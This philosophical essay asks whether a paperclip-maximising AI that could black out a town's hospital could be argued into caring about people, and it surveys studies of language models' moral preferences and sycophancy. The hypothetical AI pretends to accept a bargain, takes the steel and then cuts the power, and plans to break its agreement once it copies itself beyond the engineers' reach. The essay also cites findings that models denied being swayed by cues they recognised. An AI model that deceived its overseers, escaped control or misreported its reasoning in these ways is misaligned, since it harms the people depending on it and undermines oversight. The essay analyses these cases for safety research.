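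Williams has a broad view of what people care about and how they deliberate. People have projects, loyalties, characteristic emotional reactions and ways of evaluating things, none of which need be selfish. When they deliberate, they look for means to their ends, but they also fit several aims into a day, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more, and work out what would satisfy a vague one, such as having an entertaining evening. Imagining an outcome vividly can make them stop wanting it. Williams sees no sharp boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion.

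Most of this would have little effect on an AI with one aim, because it has no conflicting aims to weigh and a vivid description of the hospital wouldn't stir any feelings in it. But its aim might be vague. Suppose its designers never settled what counts as a paperclip. The engineer could argue that a piece of bent wire is a paperclip only if somebody might use it to hold papers together. If the AI agreed, it would have a reason to keep the town's offices running, and probably to keep the people who work in them alive. But it could also decide that any wire with the right shape counts, and nothing in its aim would make that a mistake.

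Williams takes his main example from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. A reason has to be something that a person could act on, so if Owen has a reason to enlist, he must be able to come to believe that he has it and be moved by that belief. His family's rhetoric might bring this about, but a defender of external reasons needs it to result from correct deliberation. Williams replies that Owen has no motive from which such deliberation could start, and that if he had one, his reason would be internal.

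The AI has no motive to care about the town, just as Owen has no motive to join the army. The engineer can't reason the AI into caring about the patients unless there is an argument that every rational planner must accept, whatever it cares about.

### Is it idle to tell the AI what it ought to do?

According to Williams, people who insist that someone like Owen has an external reason are suggesting that he is irrational, and this is bluff. They could sensibly call him selfish or cruel, or say that things would be better if he acted differently. Perhaps the engineer is bluffing in the same way when she tells the AI that it ought to leave the power on.

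On Gibbard's theory, the engineer is expressing a plan for what to do if one is the AI, and she can have that plan while granting that the AI thinks perfectly clearly. She would be bluffing if she meant instead that the AI would agree with her once it thought clearly. Williams says that he isn't discussing "ought", and he leaves open how it relates to having a reason. The engineer may also say that the patients' suffering is a reason for the AI to leave the power on. She would mean that the suffering is something to weigh if one is the AI, which makes no claim about the AI's motives.

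The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) explains why many philosophers are reluctant to tie reasons to desires. They want to say that some acts, such as ordering a genocide, are wrong whatever the agent wants, and that an act can be wrong only if the agent has a reason not to do it. But if people have reasons only to do what serves their desires, a man whose desires all favour genocide has no reason not to order one. The three claims conflict, and the engineer can reject the one about desires. For a plan expressivist, accepting that claim means planning to weigh only what the agent wants, and she doesn't plan that way for the case of being the AI.

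Unlike Williams, Derek Parfit held in *Reasons and motivation* (1997) that all reasons are external. If he is right, the AI has always had a reason to leave the power on, but this has made no difference to what it does. *Moral Criticism and the Metaphysics of Bluff* (2022) defends Williams's charge of bluff, but its argument ends by challenging the idea that anybody acts for reasons. If nobody does, the AI isn't cutting the power for a reason either.

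Criticism can sometimes help to produce the response the critic demands. Bagley points out in *Properly Proleptic Blame* that a person may be able to reach several conclusions by sound deliberation, depending on how she weighs the same considerations. Blame may then help her to recognize a demand she would otherwise have neglected. For example, a careless nurse who cares a little about her patients may take them more seriously after a colleague gets angry with her. But the AI at the power station doesn't have even a slight concern for patients that anger could strengthen.

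So telling this particular AI that it ought to act differently won't change its plans. The judgment is still useful to the engineer and her colleagues, because they have to decide what to build next and whether to give it this aim.

### Steel in return for light

The engineer could also offer the AI something it wants. Suppose the town can send the factory enough extra steel for 3,000 more paperclips a night. The townspeople consider sending it as bad as losing two hours of power. A night lasts ten hours. The table gives the number of paperclips the AI gets, followed by the town's score, which is its hours of power, minus two if it sends the steel.

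| | The AI leaves the power on | The AI cuts the power |
|---|---|---|
| The town sends steel | 13,000 paperclips; 8 hours | 14,000 paperclips; −2 hours |
| The town keeps its steel | 10,000 paperclips; 10 hours | 11,000 paperclips; 0 hours |

The AI gets 1,000 more paperclips by cutting the power, and the town is two hours better off keeping its steel, whatever the other does. If each simply pursues its own aim, the AI gets 11,000 paperclips and the town gets a dark night, although both would do better by exchanging steel for light. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

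Gibbard thinks that people with different goals have a reason to adopt common ones when pursuing separate goals can leave them all with less of what they want. He imagines two fathers on opposite banks of a river, each with two children in danger in a canoe nearer the other father. Each man can save either one of his own children or both of the other man's. If each favours his own, each loses a child, but if each saves as many children as he can, nobody dies. Gibbard concludes that an ideal social contract would give everyone a single scale of goals.

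The AI and the town might agree to count an hour of power as worth 500 paperclips. On this scale, exchanging steel for light scores 17,000, and the next best outcome scores 15,000. If both used the scale to decide what to do, they would make the exchange, and the AI would get 2,000 more paperclips than if both pursued only their own aims. This looks like an argument based on the AI's own aim for no longer acting on that aim alone.

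The argument assumes that the AI will do what it agrees to do. Gibbard says he is assuming that everyone will comply perfectly and that everyone knows this. But the AI would do better still by claiming to have adopted the common scale, taking the steel and then cutting the power. A father who has promised to save another man's children might be moved by the thought that the other man would have done the same for him. Gibbard, following Rawls, worries that this motive may not be strong enough when a man's own child is drowning. The AI doesn't have this motive at all. It will keep the bargain only while cheating would lose it more paperclips than it gained, for example if it would gain 1,000 on the night it cheated and lose 2,000 on every later night.

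A deal could change even the AI's aim if the AI were able to rewrite it and the engineers could check that it had done so. They might offer steel only to an AI that really valued an hour of power at 500 paperclips. An AI that wanted only paperclips might then make itself want something else as well, because this would lead to more paperclips.

### Would the AI have agreed behind a veil of ignorance?

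Gibbard also considers a reply to people who object to an established practice: "You would have agreed to it, for your own advantage, before you knew who you would turn out to be." Perhaps the engineer could tell the AI that it would have agreed to keep the lights on if it hadn't known whether it would be the AI or a patient.

An example from Gibbard shows why this might not work. Ida wants a big funeral. Jay thinks a big funeral isn't worth wanting, even for the case of being Ida. Ida gets her funeral under one social arrangement but not the other. Suppose each of them has an equal chance of turning out to be Ida or Jay. The arrangement with the funeral then has an expected value of 5 by Ida's values but only 3 by Jay's, while the other has 4 by both. So each would have agreed to a different arrangement, and neither can answer the other's objection by saying, "You would have agreed."

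An AI that planned to pursue paperclips even for the case of being a patient would disagree with the town as Jay disagrees with Ida, but about everything. Behind the veil, it would choose the blackout. If it instead planned for that case by the patient's aims, it might choose to keep the lights on. But it now knows it isn't a patient, so that choice would make a difference only if it cared about fair terms. Gibbard plans to live with others, if he can, on terms that none of them could reasonably reject. He says this plan rests on an intuition about how to live, and the AI doesn't share that intuition.

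### When the town has nothing left to offer

To explore how humans should treat AIs with different values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to fill their garages and gardens with paperclips. In a liberal society, their neighbours would leave them alone. Even if the sect came to own most of the world's resources by honest means, Carlsmith thinks this would be very different from killing people and taking what they have. He would consider it a catastrophic waste if nearly everything became paperclips, but he wouldn't think it justified the same force as would be used against an invasion.

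The town could offer the AI similar terms. The AI could have its own factory and generator and make as many paperclips as it liked, as long as it left the grid alone. Suppose this would yield 300,000 paperclips, while trying to seize the grid would yield a million if the AI succeeded and none if it failed. The AI will accept the offer while its chance of success is below 30 per cent. If it later copies itself onto machines that the engineers can't reach, and its chance rises to 90 per cent, it will break the agreement, even though its aim hasn't changed.

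Carlsmith notes that the practical benefits of tolerance often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. He thinks humans and AIs may be in that position at some crucial stages of AI development, and he is interested in arrangements that would give AIs an incentive to work with humans on fair terms. A deal made at such a stage could protect the town for years and help it prepare for a time when the AI had less to fear from the town.

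Carlsmith thinks humans should be nicer than a paperclip maximizer, which for him means giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. He excludes some preferences, such as those of sadists, but is open to treating AIs this way even if they aren't conscious. The engineer might therefore plan to let the AI have some paperclips even if it were completely in her power. But if the AI expected to get 100,000 paperclips even after a failed attack, it would attack whenever its chance of success was above about 22 per cent, instead of 30. She could avoid this by promising the paperclips only if it kept the peace.

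Gibbard describes a similar attitude towards people whose views we reject but consider reasonable. We want to live with them on terms they can accept, "even for the case of having the power to suppress them". The AI has the opposite contingency plan. When it accepts the town's terms, it already plans to cut the power if the town can no longer offer it anything or threaten to disconnect it.

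## Is there any argument that every rational planner must accept?

The AI will keep a bargain only while breaking it would mean fewer paperclips. The engineer would prefer an argument for leaving the power on that doesn't depend on what the AI happens to want. Such an argument would have to start from something every planner accepts just by planning.

The engineer's confidence that her reasons would move any clear thinker is poor evidence that they would. In his Berkeley lectures, Gibbard discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks that people mostly reach moral conclusions through emotional intuition and construct reasons afterwards. They then expect anyone who isn't biased to find those reasons convincing, which Haidt calls the "wag-the-other-dog's tail" illusion.

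### Treating like cases alike

Gibbard thinks that planning commits every planner to something. Morton sets out Gibbard's argument in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment* before criticizing it. The argument begins with planners who have decided everything, such as the gods Hera and Zeus.

1. Hera has a view on every question of fact and a plan for every situation. So for every possible act, described in purely factual terms, she counts it either as okay or as not okay.
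2. We can join the descriptions of all the acts she counts as okay with the word "or". The result is one enormously long factual description that fits those acts and no others.
3. Hera therefore accepts that okay acts share some factual property that other acts lack. If two acts are alike in every factual respect, she can't count only one of them as okay.
4. Zeus accepts this too, though he has a different property in mind, and so does anyone else who has decided everything.
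5. A person is committed to a claim if she would accept it in every fully decided state she could reach without changing her mind. Gibbard calls this the Principle of Commitment.
6. So planners who have decided very little are also committed to treating like cases alike.

This requires very little of the AI. Suppose it runs a second factory in a town exactly like the first. The AI agrees that if it is okay to black out one town, it is okay to black out the other, and it blacks out both. The engineer also can't easily show that it is making an exception of itself. It can steal steel and still condemn a rival machine that steals steel to make pencils, because there is a factual difference between the thefts: the rival's yields fewer paperclips.

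Morton thinks the Principle of Commitment is false on one reading and too weak on another. He has no view about whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman, and he believes that he has no view. If he became fully decided by adding beliefs and never giving any up, he might come to believe that the next prime minister will be a woman while still believing that he has no view on the matter. Nobody with a mind like that could function as an agent. But if we consider only minds that could function, everyone who has decided everything will believe that their own beliefs are complete. The principle then commits Morton to believing now that his beliefs are complete, and he knows they aren't.

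One could let the fully decided planner keep track of which beliefs she started with and which she added. Morton replies that she might still have false beliefs about her own state of mind. She might have settled every act in line with the long description and also believe that there is some okay act that no such description fits. Nothing she believes about any particular act contradicts this. Similarly, a consistent system of arithmetic can contain, for each number, a statement that it has some property, along with the statement that some number lacks it. If a fully decided planner can think like this, then not all such planners accept the claim about factual properties, and Gibbard can't conclude that the rest of us are committed to it.

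These objections seem to damage Gibbard's proof more than its conclusion. A plan specifies what to do in circumstances of a certain kind. If two situations were alike in every factual respect, a planner couldn't tell which one she was in, so she couldn't follow a plan that required her to act differently in each. Morton's more general point is harder to answer. Many of our plans respond to our own limits. The engineer plans to check every switch twice because she makes mistakes, and Hera would have no use for that plan. So what every unlimited planner would accept may be a poor guide to what the engineer should plan.

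### How planners come to agree

Schroeder sorts agreement among planners into three grades according to its source, and names them after grades of petrol. "High-octane" agreement comes from the meanings of words. Anyone who understands the words and follows through on her commitments must accept the claim, or at least can't deny it. Schroeder's examples include *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer "B" from "If A, then B" and "A". Many philosophers would add the rule about like cases, though Schroeder doubts that meaning guarantees it.

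Almost everyone also agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, but not because of what the words mean. Schroeder writes that people who deny it "aren't linguistically mistaken – they are evil." This is "low-octane" agreement, which has only historical causes. Torturing people for fun is uncooperative and brought our ancestors no advantage, so evolution favoured people who condemned it. But similar causes probably explain why people have thought for most of history that they owe less to distant strangers than to those nearby, a view Schroeder thinks is almost certainly false. Such causes explain why people hold a view, but they don't give anyone a reason to adopt it.

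"Medium-octane" agreement arises where the point of a question makes some answers better than others, as with strategies for tic-tac-toe. A plan would have to be self-defeating for everyone to recognize it as bad, whatever else they planned.

| Source of agreement | Examples | Does the AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | *Modus ponens*; perhaps treating like cases alike | Yes, if it reasons and plans at all |
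| The point of the question | Blocking an opponent's winning move at tic-tac-toe | Yes, where it wants what the plan is for |
| History | The wrongness of torture for fun | Only if its own history happens to lead there |

The plan to cut the power isn't self-defeating, since it yields more paperclips. Planners with very different final aims will agree about some means, but this may not help the town. The AI and the townspeople are in conflict because they both need the power station and plan to keep control of it.

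Meaning therefore seems to guarantee agreement about the form of a set of plans but not about their content, since a planner must treat like cases alike but may still treat them all horribly.

### Does acting commit us to valuing people?

Constitutivists hope to get moral content from the nature of agency. If valuing people were part of what it is to act, the AI couldn't do anything without being committed to valuing them. David Enoch, the best-known critic of constitutivism, grants in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails* that the idea is natural and attractive, because it promises to explain reasons for action without metaphysical mystery.

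In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) developed a famous version of this approach from Kant's ethics. A reflective agent can step back from any impulse and ask whether to act on it, and she needs a reason to go ahead. What counts as a reason for her depends on how she sees herself, for example as a nurse or a mother. She could give up either identity, but if she gave up every identity, she would have no reason to do anything. She needs some identity because she can't act without reasons. Korsgaard calls this need for reasons our humanity, and concludes that anyone who treats anything as a reason must value her own humanity.

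To extend this to other people, Korsgaard borrows Wittgenstein's idea that no language could be private and argues that reasons can't be private either. If you tell someone who is tormenting you to stop, she hears you giving her a reason and can't hear your words as mere noise.

An AI could have humanity in Korsgaard's sense, since that requires only the ability to reflect and act for reasons. But if the AI at the power station asks why it should make paperclips, it may find no further reason and still count them as worth making. It values its own ability to plan only as a tool, like the factory's wire cutters, and it would hand control to any other planner that could make more paperclips. The public nature of language doesn't seem to help the argument either. Other people have to be able to understand a language, and the AI understands perfectly why a patient wants the lights on, but it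 doesn't follow that the AI must give the patient's reasons any weight.

In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) answered Korsgaard with an ideally coherent Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Caligula can treat like cases alike by planning to make others suffer no matter whose position he is in, as long as that person has the power to do it.

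A Kantian might reply that this Caligula is inconsistent, because his choosing cruelty can make it worth pursuing only if his power to choose has value, and his victims have the same power. This would be a good reply to someone who thought cruelty was worthwhile because he had chosen it, but Caligula may think that suffering is worth producing no matter who chooses it. Likewise, when the engineer counts the patients' suffering against a blackout, she doesn't think it matters only because she has decided to care. The AI can also think that paperclips are worth making whether or not anyone has chosen to make them.

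Sharon Street calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. One example comes from Parfit, who imagined a man who cares equally about all his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, though he knows exactly how much the agony will hurt. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Street replies that it depends on the details of the case. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that if the man's preferences change at midnight and he starts to mind the pain, then his earlier selves are in effect working against his Tuesday self by planning for it to suffer. If he stays indifferent all through Tuesday, there is no such conflict, and Street thinks he is then very strange but not mistaken.

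The AI's aim stays the same over time, so none of its later selves objects to what it does tonight. If it instead wanted paperclips on most days and pencils on Tuesdays, it might lock away the graphite on Monday night to stop itself from making pencils the next day. The engineer could then show it that its plans were working against each other.

Gibbard and Street draw different conclusions from these characters. Street thinks an agent's reasons depend on its own values, so a truly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. Gibbard plans not to torture anyone, even in the hypothetical case where he is Caligula. He therefore thinks Caligula is wrong, although he couldn't show Caligula this by appealing to consistency.

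### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith proposed that something is worth wanting if everyone would want it once they had removed all ignorance, error and incoherence from their beliefs and desires. For morality to be objective, this agreement had to include every possible agent. If everyone who exists happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and people in another possible world might agree on something else. Smith was optimistic that people would converge as religious thinking declined and they became better at critical thinking.

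In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that this argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon, after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each brings all his judgments into harmony, studies the other's premises, and finds what seem to him good grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who looks for principles that people can justify to one another. One of them may have started from bad premises. But we can't say which premises are bad unless we already know what is worth wanting, and Smith was relying on convergence to settle that. If these two can't agree, the same method is unlikely to lead the AI to agree with us.

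Smith's new argument starts from the idea that some kinds of thing have their own standards of success. We can rank parasites by how well they feed off their hosts, for example, and doing so involves no moral judgment. Smith thinks we can also rank agents by how reliably they do what they have reason to do. If, as followers of Hume hold, an agent's reasons depend only on its own aims, then even a perfect planner's success is fragile. The planner might later acquire aims that undo its earlier work, and other agents might get in its way. It will succeed only if its aims happen to fit with theirs, or if it can dominate them or live beyond their reach.

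Smith therefore proposes that ideal agents have two further desires. They want all agents to be able to learn about the world and get what they want, and they want not to interfere with anyone who does this without interfering with others. In a world of such agents, everyone's success would be much more secure. Smith concludes that every reflective agent, human or not, has a reason to help and not to interfere, whatever else it wants. The AI would then have a strong reason to leave the power on, though it could make as many paperclips as it liked once it had met these demands.

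Smith's argument seems weakest where it moves from what would make agents secure to what each of them has reason to want. The AI would be more secure if the townspeople had no wish to interfere with it. Its own concern for them would make it more secure only if they could detect this concern and would respond to it, and an AI strong enough to ignore them doesn't need their help. Smith can answer that he is comparing whole conceptions of an ideal agent, and that his makes success more secure for all ideal agents. But that doesn't show that each agent is a better agent for fitting his conception, just as a parasite isn't a better parasite because the other members of its species would be more secure if they were all like it.

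Smith admits that his argument leaves the weight of these reasons very vague, and he postpones showing that his conception is the best one. Michael Bukoski objects that Smith relies on indefensible premises and that even if ideal agents had these desires, this wouldn't show that anyone ought to care about them. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends Smith on both points.

### The shmagent

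Suppose Korsgaard or Smith had shown that nothing counts as an agent unless it values other agents. In 2006 Enoch imagined someone who replies that he doesn't care about being an agent. He is happy to be a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim an agent must have. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess, and Enoch thinks the rules of agency would likewise bind only those who had a reason to be agents.

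If someone proved that acting requires valuing people, and so that the AI had never really acted, the AI would be a "shmagent", something that behaves like an agent but doesn't meet the requirements for agency. It could accept the proof and keep behaving the same way, and the hospital would still be dark.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is unlike chess because nobody can step outside it to decide whether to take part. A person can stop playing chess and consider whether the game is worth her time, but she is still acting and weighing reasons when she does. Even someone wondering whether to end her own life is looking for a good enough reason, so she is still meeting the standards of agency while she decides. A shmagent who says he doesn't care about agency and demands a reason to be an agent is therefore already exercising it.

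This is a good answer to a shmagent who argues. If the AI asks the engineer why it should be an agent and weighs what she tells it, it is doing what agents do. But it doesn't have to ask. Ferrero accepts that some things can be utterly indifferent to agency, and he thinks they don't challenge constitutivism because they don't take part in the argument. One of them could still control the grid. Ferrero also sets aside whether any substantial moral rules follow from the nature of agency. The features of agency he relies on are shaping one's conduct in response to reasons and being able to ask for reasons and give them, and the AI might do all of this even if every reason it gives is about paperclips.

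Other defenders think Enoch asks the wrong question. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent, just as a mother can owe things to her child even if she had no reason to become a mother. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection because both sides have misunderstood what gives the rules of agency their authority.

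A plan expressivist can accept much of the constitutivist argument. If some commitment is part of planning, nobody can plan coherently without it, and there is no point in asking a planner why she should have it. Treating like cases alike may be such a commitment. But on Gibbard's account valuing people isn't one, since a hyperplan that permits only what yields the most paperclips is complete and consistent. Constitutivists therefore have to find a hidden inconsistency in that hyperplan or deny that following it counts as planning. The denial alone would only relabel the AI's state of mind, and would give the AI no reason to change it.

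### Minds that no argument would move

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky maintains that no argument could convince every possible mind. There are about two to the power of a trillion minds that we could specify in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim about what all of them would accept has that many chances to be false.

Yudkowsky adds a physical argument. Suppose a mind accepts an argument by setting one of its transistors to +3 volts. Someone could build a nearly identical machine with a tiny grey man hidden under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and sets it to −3 volts. If the argument had to convince every mind, something nobody had built into the machine would have to appear and stop him. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds".

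He thinks people resist this conclusion because they picture a reasonable ghost inside the machine that can review the program and overrule it. An AI can review its own program, but only by using that same program. Taking away everything it assumes would leave something more like a rock than a perfectly open mind. He especially criticizes the hope that any sufficiently advanced AI must arrive at the true morality by itself.

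Chris Hallquist argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* that if the lack of an argument every rational planner must accept ruled out truth about morality, it would also rule out truth in mathematics and science. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise asks Achilles to imagine someone who accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles tries adding a premise that the conclusion follows, but a person could accept that too and still reject the conclusion, and the same is true of every further premise he adds. Other possible minds expect that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. If asked why they keep using a method that has always failed, they can cite those failures as a reason to expect it to work next time. No argument would convince such minds that the earth is billions of years old, but nobody concludes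 from this that there is no truth about its age.

Hallquist is right that failing to persuade someone doesn't show there is no truth to persuade him of. But one of his readers points out that an argument that fails to convince a rock, or a mind that rejects basic logic, may still convince every reasonably sane and intelligent mind. The arguments for relativity probably would convince every such mind, but no argument seems able to make a sane paperclip maximizer value life.

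Schroeder's account of why people agree about tic-tac-toe helps explain this. Planners need accurate predictions whatever they are trying to do. A paperclip maximizer that expected the opposite of what had always happened would soon jam its machines, so it has a reason to correct its beliefs. But giving patients no weight doesn't make a planner fail at anything it is trying to do.

This would count heavily against moral objectivity if objectivity required all sane minds to agree. But the engineer can say that the blackout is wrong no matter what anyone thinks of it, without predicting that every sane mind will come to agree.

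### Would a superintelligence discover that the blackout is wrong?

Some moral realists predict that a mind far more intelligent than ours would discover moral truths much as it would discover mathematical ones. Nobody can see or touch a number, yet we learn about numbers by reasoning, so perhaps we learn about right and wrong in the same way. People have already used reasoning to overcome some of the prejudices that evolution gave them. On this view, an AI that could master all of mathematics would also see that it is wrong to sacrifice a hospital for paperclips.

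This prediction concerns the machines people are likely to build, not every possible machine, so Yudkowsky's grey man doesn't refute it. Imagining a brilliant paperclip maximizer doesn't refute it either. We can also imagine a brilliant scientist who denies evolution, but we still expect intelligent people who study the evidence to accept evolution.

Realism alone doesn't support the prediction, however. Parfit was a realist, and he distinguished procedural rationality, such as deliberating carefully and consistently, from substantive rationality, which means caring about what there is reason to care about. The man who is indifferent to Tuesdays might deliberate flawlessly. Greater intelligence helps a planner work out what its starting points imply and make them coherent, but if several sets of values are each fully coherent, planners with different starting points may still end up disagreeing,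 as Shinger and Shcanlon did. Mathematicians can often show that an assumption is false by deriving a contradiction from it, but nobody has derived a contradiction from valuing only paperclips.

Even if the AI discovered that the blackout was wrong, its plans might not change. On Yudkowsky's view, it could know this and cut the power anyway, just as a human can know which of the Pebblesorters' heaps are correct without wanting to build them. Smith thinks a rational agent who comes to believe something is worth wanting will come to want it. If he is right, the discovery would change the AI's plans, provided the AI was rational in this sense as well as intelligent.

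For a plan expressivist, discovering the moral truth would itself be a change of plan for the AI. The engineer could still call it a discovery, since she thinks the AI would be giving up a mistake. But predicting that intelligence will lead the AI to the moral truth then means predicting that intelligence will change its plans, and skill at proving theorems is hardly evidence of that.

Experience might persuade an AI when argument fails. Some realists suggest that an AI that felt pleasure for the first time would realize that pleasure was worth having. It might, and it might then come to care about the pleasures of others, but this would depend on how it was built. A machine built differently might feel the same pleasure and return to its earlier plans.

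### Who has to prove what?

The claim that every possible rational planner must care about people implies that a rational planner who doesn't care about them is impossible. Caligula and the AI look like counterexamples, so the claim's defenders must show what is incoherent about them. They can't do this by defining "rational" or "agent" to include only those who care about people, because Caligula and the AI could give up those labels and keep their plans.

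The counterexamples don't prove that the claim is false, since people can describe something impossible without noticing. A child can talk sensibly about the largest prime number until she learns Euclid's proof that there isn't one. Someone may yet find a comparable proof that a planner can't coherently value only paperclips. In that case, it would have been a mistake to describe the AI's plans as consistent, and the engineer would have an argument to put to the AI. Yudkowsky's point would still apply, because a machine can keep following a plan after someone has proved the plan incoherent.

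Engineers deciding whether to connect a powerful AI to an electrical grid can't wait for philosophers to settle this question. If they wrongly trust reason to make the machine kind, a hospital could lose power, whereas unnecessary precautions would lose them some time and money. So when someone assures them that the machine is intelligent enough to work out what is right, they should ask for evidence about that machine, including what it has done when people gave it moral arguments.

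## Do present AI systems change their moral verdicts when given arguments?

Researchers have begun to collect evidence of this kind about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains a language model to predict text that people have written, then trains it further to give answers that people or other models rate highly. The AI in the power station story has one aim and consistent plans by stipulation, but we have to find out whether a language model has settled plans before we can ask whether arguments change them.

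### Do language models have plans?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made them choose one from each pair. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often a model chose each outcome. They then looked for a scale of value that would predict the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

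Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has a much higher average value, the model should nearly always choose it.

The larger the model, the better such a scale predicted its choices. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* less than 1 per cent of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, they picked their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o, for example, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

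The method can't easily tell a model that thinks either option is okay from one that hasn't made up its mind, which matters for plan expressivism. Both models might choose each option half the time. A model that always picked whichever option came first would also look indifferent once the researchers averaged over the two orders.

These choices also had no consequences for the models, whereas *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. The more capable models again had more consistent preferences, although the paper mentions that Yamin and colleagues found only moderate consistency in such choices. But a preference between tasks may not affect how well a model does them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) raises the same doubt about the kind of ranking used in *Utility Engineering*. It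 kept a writing task the same and varied only whether success would bring about something the model had ranked high or low, and it reports a gap between what models say they prefer and what they work for.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, dispute the idea that a model has one set of values. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and for a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts. When comparing preventing AI self-modification with preventing one death in a given world region, Claude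 Sonnet 4.6 ranked the former higher for six of seven regions in a school essay, but for none in a news article or a Reddit post.

Strictly speaking, this is coherent, since writing a school essay and a Reddit post are factually different situations. The model may also have been guessing what a reader would expect, a possibility Trhlik and colleagues leave open. But if a planner values a life differently depending on the writing assignment, it has hardly settled what a life is worth.

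Other inconsistencies are harder to excuse. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) put two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote to 82 models, 20 times each. The models chose one option 4.3 per cent of the time under one description and 68.8 per cent of the time under the other, though there was no factual difference for a plan to respond to. Moral verdicts can be unstable in a similar way. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' verdicts on everyday dilemmas mostly survived small changes of wording, but often changed when the story was told from a different point of view.

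So language models seem to have something like plans for important choices, such as whether to save a life or receive some money. On closer questions, they often look more like Joe, who has settled very little besides courting Cunégonde, than like Hera.

### Models do change their verdicts

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models from different developers argue with each other about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would accept and another refuse for safety reasons. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated answer in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 per cent. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by giving it information, GPT-5 changed its answer in 72.7 per cent of cases. The models' actions also changed, though not always to the same extent. After the debates, GPT-5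 chose a different action in 40.6 per cent of cases.

How readily a model changes its moral verdict depends on the format of the debate. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had pairs of models decide who was to blame. When both models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini changed its verdict in 41.2 per cent of them. But when the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 tended to go along with verdicts that other models had already given.

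### Is it the argument that moves them?

A model may change its verdict during an argument for reasons other than the argument. To measure the argument's effect, we need to know how often the model changes its verdict without one.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 11 recent models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.) A user then either stated the opposite opinion or expressed doubt about the answer, without giving a reason. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion than when it was simply asked again, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild expression of doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way more to doubt than to the opinion, and Claude Opus 5 didn't give way to the opinion at all.

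The models changed their verdicts most on stories where their answers had been divided when they were asked repeatedly. This is partly reasonable, since another person's opinion can be evidence, and it should count for more with someone who is undecided. But not all such changes are easy to defend this way. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models from five families which of two groups of people to save, and sometimes added a line saying that the user would be really happy if the model favoured one group. Across this test and two others, short cues like this one changed how often models chose an option by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. Some cues had the opposite of the intended effect, and in 78 per cent of those cases the model recognized the cue when the researchers asked about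 it, but denied that it had made any difference. A model's account of why it changed its mind is therefore weak evidence that an argument persuaded it.

Whether a model adopts a view also depends on who is said to hold it. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, using a seven-point scale. They gave each model a position it hadn't favoured and varied only whose position they said it was. GPT-4o adopted the position 91 per cent of the time when they presented it as GPT-4o's own earlier answer, 44 per cent when they attributed it to the user, and 17 per cent when they attributed it to another AI. The newer models were much less sensitive to attribution. In a separate experiment with arguments, models moved readily towards positions close to their own but rarely adopted distant ones. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness, as rated by another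 model, explained little of this pattern.

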